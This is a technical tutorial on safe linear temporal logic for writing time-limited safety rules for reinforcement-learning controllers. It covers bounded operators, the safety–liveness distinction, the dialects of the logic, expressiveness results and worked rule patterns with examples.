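# Writing time-limited safety rules for learned controllers in safe linear temporal logic

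## Rules about behaviour over time, and what makes one a safety rule

Safe linear temporal logic, or safe LTL, is a formal language for rules about how a system behaves over time. Its grammar allows only rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. Engineers use it to specify what a controller must not do, precisely enough for software to check or enforce the rule. Many such rules contain a time limit, such as "after getting wet, stay away from the charger for three steps".

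A run consists of *time steps*, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a controller picks an action at each one. A learned controller, usually a neural network, is trained rather than programmed by hand. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring more total reward. Engineers generally treat the trained network as a black box, so a rule for it has to concern what it does, step by step, rather than how it decides.

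Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, describe an agent that learns to cycle between a reward zone and a charging station. The reward zone lies inside a wet area, and a drying area lies elsewhere. Once wet, the agent must not go to the charger unless it has first visited the drying area or three time steps have passed. The agent may stand in the water or at the charger, so whether it has broken the rule depends on the order and timing of its visits and can't be judged from a single state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, similarly contrast "the tank never falls below one litre", which is a condition on each moment separately, with "a valve, once opened, stays open for at least three seconds", which is a condition on a stretch of time.

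### States, labels and traces

As an example, a robot moves on a floor of six cells. It starts in A and its goal is to reach C, but the direct route goes through a hazard.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |
| A (start) | B (hazard) | C (goal) |

The standard model of such an environment is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, one of them initial (the six cells, starting in A), a set of actions (up, down, left, right, stay), and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. On a slippery floor, "right" in A might lead to B with probability 0.9 and leave the robot in A with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. Learning also requires a reward function, such as 10 points for arriving in C.

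A *policy* maps the history so far to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. A learned controller is a policy. In the grid example, "up in A, right in D and E, down in F, stay in C" is a policy for the cells the robot visits when following it. This policy is memoryless because it depends only on the current cell.

A *proposition* is a yes-or-no fact about the current state. The grid has two, *hazard* and *goal*. The *labelling function* L assigns to each state the set of propositions true there. Here L(B) = {hazard}, L(C) = {goal}, and the other four cells get the empty set ∅. In Reed and Lahijanian's setting, the states are points in a continuous space and each proposition corresponds to a region of that space, but the labelling works the same way. Applying L to every state of a run gives the *trace*, a sequence with one set per time step, starting at step 0. If the robot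 takes the shortcut A, B, C and then stays at C, the trace is ∅, {hazard}, {goal}, {goal}, and so on. If it takes the detour A, D, E, F, C and stays there, the trace is ∅, ∅, ∅, ∅, {goal}, {goal}, and so on.

Temporal rules apply only to traces, so a formula can mention a wet floor only if someone has defined a proposition for it. Traces are infinite by convention, although real machines are eventually switched off. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) defend this convention in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, even for testing and monitoring. They argue that the system's behaviour continues and only the observation of it is finite.

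### Why a reward may not secure the rule

Subtracting reward whenever a learner breaks a rule, the obvious way to teach the rule, works only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose that every move in the grid succeeds, arriving in C earns a reward of 10 once, entering B subtracts 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward or penalty by 0.9. Reinforcement learning normally maximises the expected value of such a discounted sum. The shortcut then earns −1 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.9² = 7.2, and the detour earns 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.56, so the best policy by this measure goes through the hazard. A penalty above about 1.71 reverses the order, but someone has to find that number, and it changes with the discount, the length of the detour and the size of the reward.

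Even a well-chosen penalty does little to prevent unsafe behaviour during training, because the learner typically discovers the penalty by incurring it. Alshiekh and colleagues start from the observation that algorithms that find reward-maximising policies do not necessarily guarantee safety, either during learning or afterwards. More refined methods tune the weight of the penalty automatically. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these methods often work well in practice but cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time.

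Timing rules are hard to enforce through a reward that depends on only one transition (a state, an action and the next state), which is a common definition and the one Alshiekh and colleagues use. Suppose that in two runs the wet-area agent steps onto the charger from the same spot without having visited the drying area, but it left the water two steps ago in the first run and twenty steps ago in the second. Both runs get the same reward for this transition, although only the first breaks the rule. One fix is to add the missing memory to the state, for instance as a counter of the steps since the agent was last wet, so that the reward can depend on it. But building the counter requires an exact statement of the rule, which has often been missing in practice. Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, complain that engineers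 in their field define both tasks and safeguards informally, which leads to ambiguous goals and no guarantees.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for such exact statements. It takes propositional logic, with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators that refer to later points in a trace.

Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, credits modern temporal logic to Arthur Prior, a philosopher interested in free will and divine foreknowledge, who published a logic of "sometime in the future" and "sometime in the past" in 1957. Hans Kamp added "until" in his 1968 doctoral dissertation. Vardi calls *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) the "big bang" for program checking. Pnueli cared about programs such as operating systems, which ideally never halt, so comparing their final output with their input is not a useful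 way to check them. The same is true of a controller that runs all day.

Pnueli's paper has just two temporal operators, "always" and "eventually". The version now standard takes "next" and "until" as basic and derives the other two. Here are all four, read on the shortcut trace ∅, {hazard}, {goal}, {goal}, and so on:

| Operator | Holds at step i when | On the shortcut trace |
|---|---|---|
| next, ○φ | φ holds at step i+1 | ○hazard holds at step 0 |
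| always, □φ | φ holds at step i and at every later step | □¬hazard fails at steps 0 and 1, and holds from step 2 on |
| eventually, ◇φ | φ holds at step i or at some later step | ◇goal holds at step 0 |
| until, φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i to j−1 | ¬hazard U goal fails at step 0, because the hazard comes first |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 0. The detour therefore satisfies both □¬hazard and ¬hazard U goal, and the shortcut satisfies neither. "Until" differs a little from the everyday word because ψ must occur, and if it occurs immediately, φ need never hold. Operators can also be nested, as in □(hazard → ○¬hazard), which means that whenever the robot is in the hazard, it is out again one step later. The shortcut does satisfy this formula.

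None of the four operators includes a numerical time limit. Pnueli noted that one may want to know whether a system responds within milliseconds or within ten seconds, but expressly set such questions aside. In LTL, a limit of k steps has to be written with repeated uses of "next".

### Safety, liveness and the bad prefix

In the same year, *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divided the properties one may want to prove about a program into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. The paper did not formally define either. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) dates the rigorous definition of safety to 1984 and that of liveness to a 1985 paper by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider.

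The rigorous versions turn on what a finite observation can settle. A finite start u of a trace is a *bad prefix* for a formula φ if u violates φ whatever infinite continuation follows. (Amjad and colleagues take this notion from Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi.) Then:

- φ is a *safety property* if every trace that violates φ begins with a bad prefix.
- φ is a *liveness property* if φ has no bad prefixes, so that every finite start has some continuation that satisfies φ.

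"Never enter the hazard", written □¬hazard, is a safety rule. Any trace that violates it has a first position n at which *hazard* is true, and positions 0 to n form a bad prefix because nothing the robot does later can undo the visit. On the shortcut, the bad prefix is ∅, {hazard}.

"Reach the goal within 5 steps" is a safety property, although it resembles a liveness property in requiring that something happen. A trace that violates it has no *goal* at any of the steps 0 to 5, and those six positions are already a bad prefix because reaching the goal at step 6 or later cannot undo the violation.

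Without the deadline, the rule is a liveness property instead of a safety property. A robot that shuttles between A and D forever violates "reach the goal some day", ◇goal. But after a recording of a million steps, the robot could still head for C next. No finite start of a run rules out reaching the goal later, so ◇goal has no bad prefix. An observer can confirm that the rule is met by seeing the robot arrive, but can never detect a violation.

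The drying rule falls on the safety side. Its bad prefixes end, at the latest, when the wet agent reaches the charger too early.

Many rules are neither pure safety nor pure liveness. One example is ¬hazard U goal, which the shortcut violates with the bad prefix ∅, {hazard} and the shuttling robot violates without any bad prefix. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For this formula, the two parts are "no hazard before the goal" and "the goal some day". Amjad and colleagues prove the theorem by another route, with all their proofs formalised in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They also describe a common kind of requirement that finite observation can neither confirm nor refute, such as □(request → ◇acknowledge), which requires every request to be acknowledged eventually. After any finite start, a future of nothing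 but requests would violate the formula, and a future of nothing but acknowledgements would satisfy it, so a run-time monitor can never reach a verdict. If the acknowledgement has a deadline, the monitor can report a violation when the deadline is missed.

A violation of a safety formula shows after finitely many steps, so a simple machine can detect it. A *finite automaton* has finitely many internal states, reads a trace one step at a time, and changes state according to a fixed table. For every safety formula in LTL, there is a finite automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes. The automaton supplies the memory that the reward function lacked. Lamport asserted in 1977 that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant, which is a condition on single states. The automaton's current state can serve as such a variable, much like the counter of steps since the agent was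 last wet.

Preventing a bad prefix, unlike detecting one, takes a model of the environment as well as the rule. Suppose the robot is in D at step 4 and must reach the goal by step 5. The trace so far, five empty sets, is not a bad prefix, because a trace with *goal* at step 5 could still satisfy the rule. But the robot can't get there in time, because C is three moves away. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything has gone wrong. A *shield* is a component that uses the rule and the model to let a controller take only those actions from which it can still keep the rule with the required probability.

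All this works only for safety properties, but plain LTL can also express other kinds because it includes unbounded "eventually" and "until". Safe LTL leaves those two operators out of its grammar, so every formula written in it is a safety property, and the writer doesn't have to prove this.

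## The grammar of safe LTL and the exact meaning of its bounded operators

Reed and Lahijanian define safe LTL by a grammar with six clauses:

φ ::= p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | ○φ | □φ

The bars separate the alternatives, p stands for any proposition, and each φ on the right stands for any formula already built. A formula is either a *literal* (a proposition or its negation), two formulas joined by "and" or "or", or a formula with "next" or "always" in front. For example, ¬hazard, ○¬hazard, ¬hazard ∨ ○¬hazard and □(¬hazard ∨ ○¬hazard) are all formulas. The last is the earlier rule □(hazard → ○¬hazard) written without its arrow, since φ → ψ is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ.

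The grammar allows negation only directly in front of a proposition. With free negation one could write ¬□p, which means that p fails at some point, and that is not a safety property. One can test a formula with negations elsewhere by pushing them inwards: ¬(φ ∧ ψ) becomes ¬φ ∨ ¬ψ, ¬(φ ∨ ψ) becomes ¬φ ∧ ¬ψ, ¬○φ becomes ○¬φ, and ¬□φ becomes ◇¬φ. If the result, called the *negation normal form*, still contains an "eventually" or an "until", the formula lies outside the grammar. An arrow also negates its left side, because φ → ψ is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ. This is harmless when the left side is a single proposition, but □(□p → q) becomes □(◇¬p ∨ q), which is not a safety property.

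### Why the grammar yields only safety properties

Sistla (1994) proved in *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic* that each of these constructions preserves safety. A literal concerns only the current step, so a trace that violates it has a bad prefix of length one. Now suppose that φ and ψ are safety properties.

- A trace that violates ○φ violates φ from step 1 on. Put the set for step 0 in front of the bad prefix that starts there, and the result is a bad prefix for ○φ.
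- A trace that violates φ ∧ ψ violates one of the two, and a bad prefix for that one will do.
- A trace that violates φ ∨ ψ violates both, so it has a bad prefix for each. The longer of the two is bad for both.
- A trace that violates □φ violates φ from some step n on. The first n sets, followed by the bad prefix that starts at n, form a bad prefix for □φ.

The argument for "or" does not extend to "eventually". ◇φ is equivalent to the infinite disjunction φ ∨ ○φ ∨ ○○φ ∨ …, and among infinitely many bad prefixes there need not be a longest. The same problem arises for unbounded "until", which is why the robot that shuttles between A and D forever violates ¬hazard U goal without any bad prefix. A time limit of k steps leaves only k+1 terms in the disjunction, so there is again a longest bad prefix. The grammar therefore includes bounded until but not unbounded until.

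Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call a formula *syntactically safe* if its negation normal form has no temporal operators except "next" and "release", a relative of "until" that includes "always" as a special case. This can be checked in one pass through the formula. Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is a safety property is much harder. Sistla proved that problem PSPACE-complete, which means that all known methods can take time exponential in the length of the formula. The syntactic test's only errors are that it rejects some safe formulas. For instance, it rejects (p U q) ∨ □p because of the "until", but the formula is safe because every trace that violates it has a finite prefix ending at a step where neither p nor q holds, with no q before it.

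Kupferman and Vardi also proved that every trace that violates a syntactically safe formula has an *informative* bad prefix, on which a step-by-step evaluation of the formula reveals the violation. This prefix may be longer than the shortest bad prefix. In one of their examples, □(p ∨ (○q ∧ ○¬q)), the part ○q ∧ ○¬q is a contradiction, so a single state without p is already a bad prefix. A checker that doesn't recognise the contradiction needs one more state to find the violation.

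### The bounded operators, position by position

Giving up unbounded "until" is often a minor restriction, because many obligations have a deadline anyway. Heim and Dimitrova (2023), in *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications*, give the example of an office door that must stay locked at night and must eventually open if there is a fire. A controller generated from these two rules can wait until morning to open the door, which satisfies "eventually" but clearly not the intent of the rule.

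Reed and Lahijanian treat the bounded operators as abbreviations. Their meanings at step i are:

| Operator | Holds at step i when |
|---|---|
| bounded eventually, ◇≤k φ | φ holds at one or more of the steps i, i+1, …, i+k |
| bounded always, □≤k φ | φ holds at all of the steps i, i+1, …, i+k |
| bounded until, φ U≤k ψ | ψ holds at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ i+k, and φ holds at every step from i to j−1 |
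| bounded weak until, φ W≤k ψ | the condition for φ U≤k ψ is met, or φ holds at all of the steps i, i+1, …, i+k |

Bounded operators count the current step, so a limit of k covers k+1 positions. The formula □≤3 φ constrains four positions, the current one and the next three, so constraining exactly three requires □≤2 φ. Similarly, Heim and Dimitrova need a countdown timer of duration 51 for an "eventually" with limit 50.

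Suppose the wet-area agent is in the water at step 0 only. Let *drying* be true when it is in the drying area, and *charger* when it is at the charger. In the table below, each run continues with empty sets, and all four formulas are evaluated at step 0.

| Formula | {wet}, ∅, {drying}, {charger} | {wet}, ∅, ∅, {charger} | {wet}, ∅, ∅, ∅, {charger} |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇≤3 drying | holds | fails | fails |
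| □≤3 ¬charger | fails | fails | holds |
| ¬charger U≤3 drying | holds | fails | fails |
| ¬charger W≤3 drying | holds | fails | holds |

In the middle run, the agent reaches the charger at step 3, the last of the four positions, so it arrives one step too early. The drying rule needs the weak operator because an agent that waits long enough never has to visit the drying area.

### Writing the limits out

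Bounded until obeys a simple recursion:

φ U≤0 ψ = ψ

φ U≤k ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○(φ U≤k−1 ψ)), for k ≥ 1

Either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the rest of the obligation starts at the next step with one step less to go. With no steps left, ψ has to hold at once. For k = 2, applying the recursion repeatedly gives:

φ U≤2 ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○(φ U≤1 ψ))

φ U≤2 ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○(ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○(φ U≤0 ψ))))

φ U≤2 ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○(ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○ψ)))

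"Next" distributes over "and" and "or", so one can also flatten the result, with ○² for two "nexts" in a row:

φ U≤2 ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○ψ) ∨ (φ ∧ ○φ ∧ ○²ψ)

In the three alternatives, ψ holds after zero, one or two steps. The flat form is easier to read but grows faster. For k = 10, both forms contain ψ 11 times, but the flat form contains φ 55 times and the nested form contains it 10 times.

The expansion uses only "and", "or" and "next". Reed and Lahijanian mention it for propositions and their negations, but it works for any φ and ψ in the grammar, so the bounded until of two safe LTL formulas is again a safe LTL formula. The same goes for the simpler operators:

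□≤0 φ = φ, and □≤k φ = φ ∧ ○□≤k−1 φ

◇≤0 φ = φ, and ◇≤k φ = φ ∨ ○◇≤k−1 φ

Weak until is the disjunction of two operators that already have expansions:

φ W≤k ψ = (φ U≤k ψ) ∨ □≤k φ

Expanding both halves by one step gives ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○(φ U≤k−1 ψ)) ∨ (φ ∧ ○□≤k−1 φ). The last two terms share the factor φ and a "next", and collecting them leaves

φ W≤k ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○(φ W≤k−1 ψ))

which is the recursion for bounded until over again. Only the end differs, because φ W≤0 ψ is ψ ∨ φ. When time runs out, the strong operator requires ψ and the weak one also accepts φ.

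Heim and Dimitrova build the operators in the opposite order but give them the same meanings. They take weak until and "eventually" as basic, then define φ U≤k ψ as (φ W≤k ψ) ∧ ◇≤k ψ and □≤k φ as φ W≤k false.

### Negating a bounded operator

¬□≤k φ is ◇≤k ¬φ, and ¬◇≤k φ is □≤k ¬φ. Bounded until takes slightly more thought. It fails if ψ holds at none of the k+1 positions. It also fails if, at one of them, φ and ψ are both false and ψ has not held before. Together these two cases make a weak until:

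¬(φ U≤k ψ) = ¬ψ W≤k (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ)

¬(φ W≤k ψ) = ¬ψ U≤k (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ)

For the drying rule, the second law turns ¬(¬charger W≤3 drying) into ¬drying U≤3 (charger ∧ ¬drying). This means that the agent is at the charger within three steps and has not been in the drying area up to and including that moment. A monitor for the rule has to detect exactly this event after each visit to the water.

The negation of a formula with only "next" and bounded operators is thus another such formula, so one can write "not" in front of it without leaving safe LTL. Negating an unbounded "always", however, produces an unbounded "eventually", and the result belongs to *co-safe* LTL, where every trace that satisfies a formula does so after finitely many steps, whatever follows. Reed and colleagues use co-safe LTL for what a spacecraft should achieve, such as photographing a target, and safe LTL for what it must avoid.

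### Dialects

Several languages are called safe LTL, safety LTL or something similar, and a formula that is legal in one paper may not be legal in another. The spacecraft paper by Reed and colleagues, for instance, gives nearly the same grammar as Reed and Lahijanian but leaves out "or". On a strict reading, that grammar can't express bounded until. "Next" and "always" distribute over "and", so without "or" every formula is equivalent to a conjunction of requirements, each of which fixes one literal either at one step or from one step onwards. Now p U≤1 q holds on the trace {q}, ∅, ∅, … and also on {p}, {q}, ∅, ∅, …. A conjunction that both traces satisfy can't constrain p or q at step 0, where the traces disagree on both. At later steps it can only require propositions to be false, since the first trace is empty after step 0. But then the all-empty trace also satisfies the conjunction, although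 it violates p U≤1 q. The omission doesn't affect the paper's own safety rule, which forbids low battery power and overly fast reaction wheels at all times, because □¬(p₁ ∨ p₂) is equivalent to □¬p₁ ∧ □¬p₂.

*On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (2021) defines the larger language, *Safety LTL*, as LTL in negation normal form without "until". Safety LTL keeps two related unbounded operators, weak until and release. Weak until, φ W ψ, means □φ ∨ (φ U ψ). Release, ψ R φ, means that φ holds up to and including the first step at which ψ holds, or forever if ψ never does. Each can be expressed using the other, because φ W ψ equals ψ R (φ ∨ ψ) and ψ R φ equals φ W (φ ∧ ψ). "Always" is the special case φ W false. Heim and Dimitrova's *SafeLTL_B* adds bounded operators to Safety LTL, with the limit in square brackets, so their W[3] is W≤3.

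*Reactive Synthesis from Extended Bounded Response LTL Specifications* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2020) uses intervals instead of single limits. The formula φ U[a,b] ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j between i+a and i+b and φ holds at every step from i to j−1. U≤k is therefore U[0,k], and a lower end above 0 adds a minimum delay. The language has three layers. The bottom layer has bounded operators, "next" and unrestricted negation. The middle layer adds "always" and release, but it does not allow "or" between its formulas and allows only a bottom-layer formula to the left of a release. The top layer joins middle-layer formulas with "and" and "or".

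Intervals make it even easier to miscount positions. In one of Cimatti and colleagues' examples, a thermostat should send the signal *on* during the interval [h₁, h₂] and then stop. Their formula combines □[h₁,h₂] *on* with the requirement that *off* hold from step h₂ onward, so both parts cover step h₂. If *off* means the absence of *on*, no trace can satisfy both, and the second part should start at h₂+1.

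Mission-time LTL, which engineers use to monitor aircraft and spacecraft, also measures intervals in steps, but its traces are finite and its "until" requires φ to hold only from step i+a onwards, not from step i. The two definitions of "until" agree when a = 0 and can disagree otherwise. For example, p U[2,4] q holds on the trace ∅, ∅, {q} in mission-time LTL, but fails on every trace that starts this way in the language of Cimatti and colleagues.

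Metric temporal logic uses real time for its limits. In the version in *Expressive Completeness of Metric Temporal Logic* (2012), a trace is a function from the real numbers to sets of propositions, and the interval on an "until" can have any rational endpoints, so a limit of 2.5 seconds is possible. The interval lies strictly after the present, so a ψ that holds only now does not satisfy the "until". Heim and Dimitrova use discrete steps partly because synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a specification, is undecidable for metric temporal logic, even for its safety fragment.

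| Language | Temporal operators | Form of a time limit | How to write U≤k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LTL with "next" and "always" | ○, □ | repeated ○ | expand it |
| Spacecraft grammar | ○, □, without "or" | repeated ○ | impossible for k ≥ 1 |
| Safety LTL | ○, W, R, □ | repeated ○ | expand it |
| SafeLTL_B | ○[n], ◇[n], W[n], W | one number | W[k] and ◇[k] together |
| Extended Bounded Response LTL | ○, U[a,b], R, □, in layers | interval of steps | U[0,k] |
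| Mission-time LTL | U[a,b] and relatives, on finite traces | interval of steps | U[0,k] |
| Metric temporal logic | U and "since", each with an interval | interval of real time | only a real-time analogue |

### Shorter formulas, but no new properties

Every bounded operator expands into "next", "and" and "or", so adding bounded operators to a language that already has these three doesn't allow it to express any new properties. In 1994 Sistla wrote the rule that a resource must be allocated within two steps of a request in expanded form, as □(request → (alloc ∨ ○alloc ∨ ○○alloc)).

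Bounded operators make formulas shorter. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so a one-hour limit can be written as a number with five decimal digits, or 16 binary ones. Without bounded operators, the same limit takes 36,000 nested "next" operators. In general, a binary number with n digits can represent almost 2ⁿ steps. Heim and Dimitrova, like Cimatti and colleagues, call the bounded notation exponentially more succinct in this sense.

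Any plain LTL formula for ◇≤k p needs at least k nested "next" operators, so the long chain is unavoidable. Repeating a state in a trace never changes the truth of a formula without "next", as Sistla showed for the safe fragment. Each level of nested "next" raises the number of repetitions that can matter by one, so a formula with n levels has the same value whether a state occurs n+1 or n+2 times in a row. But ◇≤k p holds if k empty sets come before the first p and fails if k+1 do, so n must be at least k. The short notation does not by itself make the formula's automaton smaller.

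### Waiting without a limit

The rule ¬charger W drying, "no charging before a visit to the drying area, however long that takes", is a safety property, but the grammar with only "next" and "always" cannot express it. The grammar can express every version of the rule that has a time limit.

To see why, suppose that someone proposes a formula in that grammar, and let N be the number of "nexts" in it. Write ∅ᴺ for N empty sets in a row, and compare two traces that repeat forever:

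T₁: {wet} ∅ᴺ {drying} ∅ᴺ {charger} ∅ᴺ, and again from the start

T₂: {wet} ∅ᴺ {charger} ∅ᴺ {drying} ∅ᴺ, and again from the start

T₁ satisfies the rule and T₂ violates it. But any window of N+1 consecutive positions contains exactly one non-empty set, so the order of the visits cannot be read from a single window, and the same windows recur forever in both traces. A part of the formula without "always" depends only on the window that starts at the current step. A part □φ, where φ depends only on that window, holds if φ is true for every window from the current step onward. Those windows are the same at every position of both traces, so □φ has the same truth value at every position of both. Applying this argument to each □ from the innermost outwards shows that the truth of the whole formula at step 0 depends only on the first window, which is {wet} ∅ᴺ in both traces. The proposed formula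 therefore has the same truth value on both traces and cannot express the rule. The same two traces show that no such formula can express □(wet → (¬charger W drying)), which applies the rule after every visit to the water.

With weak until, safety LTL can express every safety property that LTL can express. Sistla believed this in 1994 and outlined a proof, but omitted the full proof because part of it was very complex. *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2021) credits Chang and colleagues with proving it, and *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages* (2022) contains a direct, self-contained proof. Safety LTL still cannot express some safety properties, because LTL as a whole cannot express them. One example is "the lamp is off at every even-numbered step", with no condition on the odd ones, which a finite automaton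 can check easily.

The 2020 paper left open whether Extended Bounded Response LTL is as expressive as Safety LTL. In 2021 Cimatti and colleagues proved that it is not. Their counterexample has the form of a latch, such as □(fault → □¬motor), "once a fault occurs, the motor stays off for good". The proof again compares two traces. In the first, the motor runs briefly and a fault occurs much later. The second is identical except that the motor runs once more, long after the fault. If the gaps are long enough, the same short windows occur in both traces, and no formula of the language is true on one and false on the other.

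So neither this language nor the grammar with "next" and "always" contains the other. Reed and Lahijanian's grammar allows the latch rule as written, while the layered language can express ¬charger W drying as drying R (¬charger ∨ drying). Cimatti and colleagues also showed that adding past operators to the layered language makes it as expressive as Safety LTL. With these operators, the latch rule becomes "whenever the motor runs, there has been no fault so far". The layers reduce the computational complexity of synthesis. Deciding whether any controller can satisfy a specification is EXPTIME-complete in the version with past operators and 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL in general.

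## Turning a waiting rule or a deadline into a formula

Requirements seldom include everything that a bounded formula needs. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalised 146 requirements for a robot that helps people to dress, using FRET, a NASA tool that translates structured English into temporal logic. Where a requirement asked only for a "timely" response, the team got a time limit from a specialist who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory. "Timely" became "within 5 ticks" in one requirement and "within 30 seconds" in another. Over ten weeks, the team spent about ten hours with this specialist clarifying vague or incomplete wording.

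For a waiting rule, the writer has to name the trigger, the restricted action, the condition that ends the wait early (if there is one) and the number of steps. Suppose the six-cell grid has a washing station in D, and the rule is "after the hazard, stay away from the goal for two steps, unless you have washed first". The trigger is *hazard*, the restricted action is being at the *goal*, the release condition is *wash*, and the count is 2. Two decisions remain:

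- Does the trigger's own step count? Here it makes no difference, because the robot can't be in B and C at once.
- Does a new trigger restart the wait? Here it should, because a robot that stays in the hazard keeps getting dirty.

The formula is then □(hazard → (¬goal W≤2 wash)). The shortcut A, B, C violates it, but the route A, B, E, F, C satisfies it because the robot reaches C three steps after the hazard.

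For a deadline, a required response takes the place of the restricted action, and there is no release condition.

### A catalogue of patterns

*A Verified Approach for Checking Real-Time Specification Patterns* (2013) cites a 1999 study by Dwyer of 500 specification examples, which found that a small number of patterns covered 80% of the temporal requirements. The paper adds time to those patterns with two modifiers, "within" an interval and "lasting" a duration. The table below does something similar for discrete steps. After the steps shown, each trace continues with empty sets, except that the valve stays open.

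| Rule | Formula | Satisfied by | Violated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No c together with w or in the next 2 steps | □(w → □≤2 ¬c) | {w}, ∅, ∅, {c} | {w}, ∅, {c} |
| No c in the 2 steps after w, but c together with w is fine | □(w → ○□≤1 ¬c) | {w, c}, ∅, ∅, {c} | {w, c}, {c} |
| No c together with w or in the next 2 steps, unless d comes first | □(w → (¬c W≤2 d)) | {w}, {d}, {c} | {w}, {c}, {d} |
| At least 2 free steps between uses of c, each lasting one step | □(c → ○□≤1 ¬c) | {c}, ∅, ∅, {c} | {c}, ∅, {c} |
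| The same, but a use may last several steps | □((c ∧ ○¬c) → ○□≤1 ¬c) | {c}, {c}, ∅, ∅, {c} | {c}, {c}, ∅, {c} |
| A valve that closes stays closed for 3 steps | □((open ∧ ○close) → ○□≤2 close) | {open}, {close}, {close}, {close}, {open} | {open}, {close}, {close}, {open} |
| Grant g at most 2 steps after request r | □(r → ◇≤2 g) | {r}, ∅, {g} | {r}, ∅, ∅, {g} |
| Leave the hazard zone h within 2 steps | □(h → ◇≤2 ¬h) | {h}, {h}, ∅ | {h}, {h}, {h} |
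| If clients 1 and 2 ask together, serve 1 first, within 2 steps | □((r₁ ∧ r₂) → (¬g₂ U≤2 g₁)) | {r₁, r₂}, {g₁}, {g₂} | {r₁, r₂}, {g₂}, {g₁} |

The rule "wait k steps after w before c" can be written as □(w → □≤k ¬c), or as □(w → ○□≤k−1 ¬c) if w and c can hold at the same step. Both formulas allow c again k+1 steps after w. They differ only at the step where w holds, since □≤k ¬c is equivalent to ¬c ∧ ○□≤k−1 ¬c. If w and c are places that don't overlap, the two formulas agree on every trace the agent can produce. When they can overlap, the first formula forbids w and c from holding together, and the second allows it.

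When a rule sets a minimum gap between two uses of an action, the trigger and the restricted action are the same proposition, c. The formula needs a "next" operator before □≤k, because without it □(c → □≤k ¬c) would require c to be false whenever it is true, which forbids c altogether.

When a use can last several steps, the gap has to start when the use ends. Lepri, Ölveczky and Ábrahám (2010), in *Model Checking Classes of Metric LTL Properties of Object-Oriented Real-Time Maude Specifications*, give the example of a breathing machine that must run for at least two minutes between two pauses. Their formula is □(p → (p W □≤r ¬p)), where p means that the machine is pausing. A pause can last any length of time, but after it ends, no new one can start for time r. The grammar with only "next" and "always" lacks an unbounded weak until. However, if time is discrete and the machine must run for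 at least m steps between pauses, the rule is equivalent to a formula in that grammar, □((p ∧ ○¬p) → ○□≤m−1 ¬p), where p ∧ ○¬p picks out the last step of a pause.

**Holding times.** The valve rule uses the same device. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a hot-water tank with an inflow valve. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, and one time step is one second. Their formula, with X for "next" and G for "always", has one part for each direction:

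G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

If the valve is open at step i and closed at step i+1, it must also be closed at steps i+2 and i+3, for three steps in all. The table gives the first part in bounded notation. Such a rule needs at least two "nexts". Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, print a rule for staying in a cell one step longer with only one "next", which makes the rule true of every trace.

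The tank formula detects a switch only if both settings appear in the trace, so a valve that opened just before step 0 may close at step 1 without violating the formula. If this matters, the writer has to add a part without "always", such as open → □≤2 open, which applies only at step 0.

A holding time also limits when an action can safely begin. The tank holds 100 litres, and up to 2 litres a second can flow in while nothing flows out, so three seconds can add 6 litres. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

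A deadline can be written as □(r → ◇≤k g), which Cimatti and colleagues call a typical bounded response requirement. Goodall and Belardinelli train an agent on the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and can replenish its oxygen only at the surface. One of their two rules is □(diver → ◇≤30 surface), which requires the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. *SAFEMIND* (2025), a safety benchmark for household robots run by language models, includes instructions with deadlines, such as pouring the oil no more than two steps after switching on the stove.

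A deadline can also apply without a trigger. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, list periodic recharging among the constraints that real systems often need besides safety. With time counted in steps, the formula is □◇≤k charge, which requires a charge in every window of k+1 positions.

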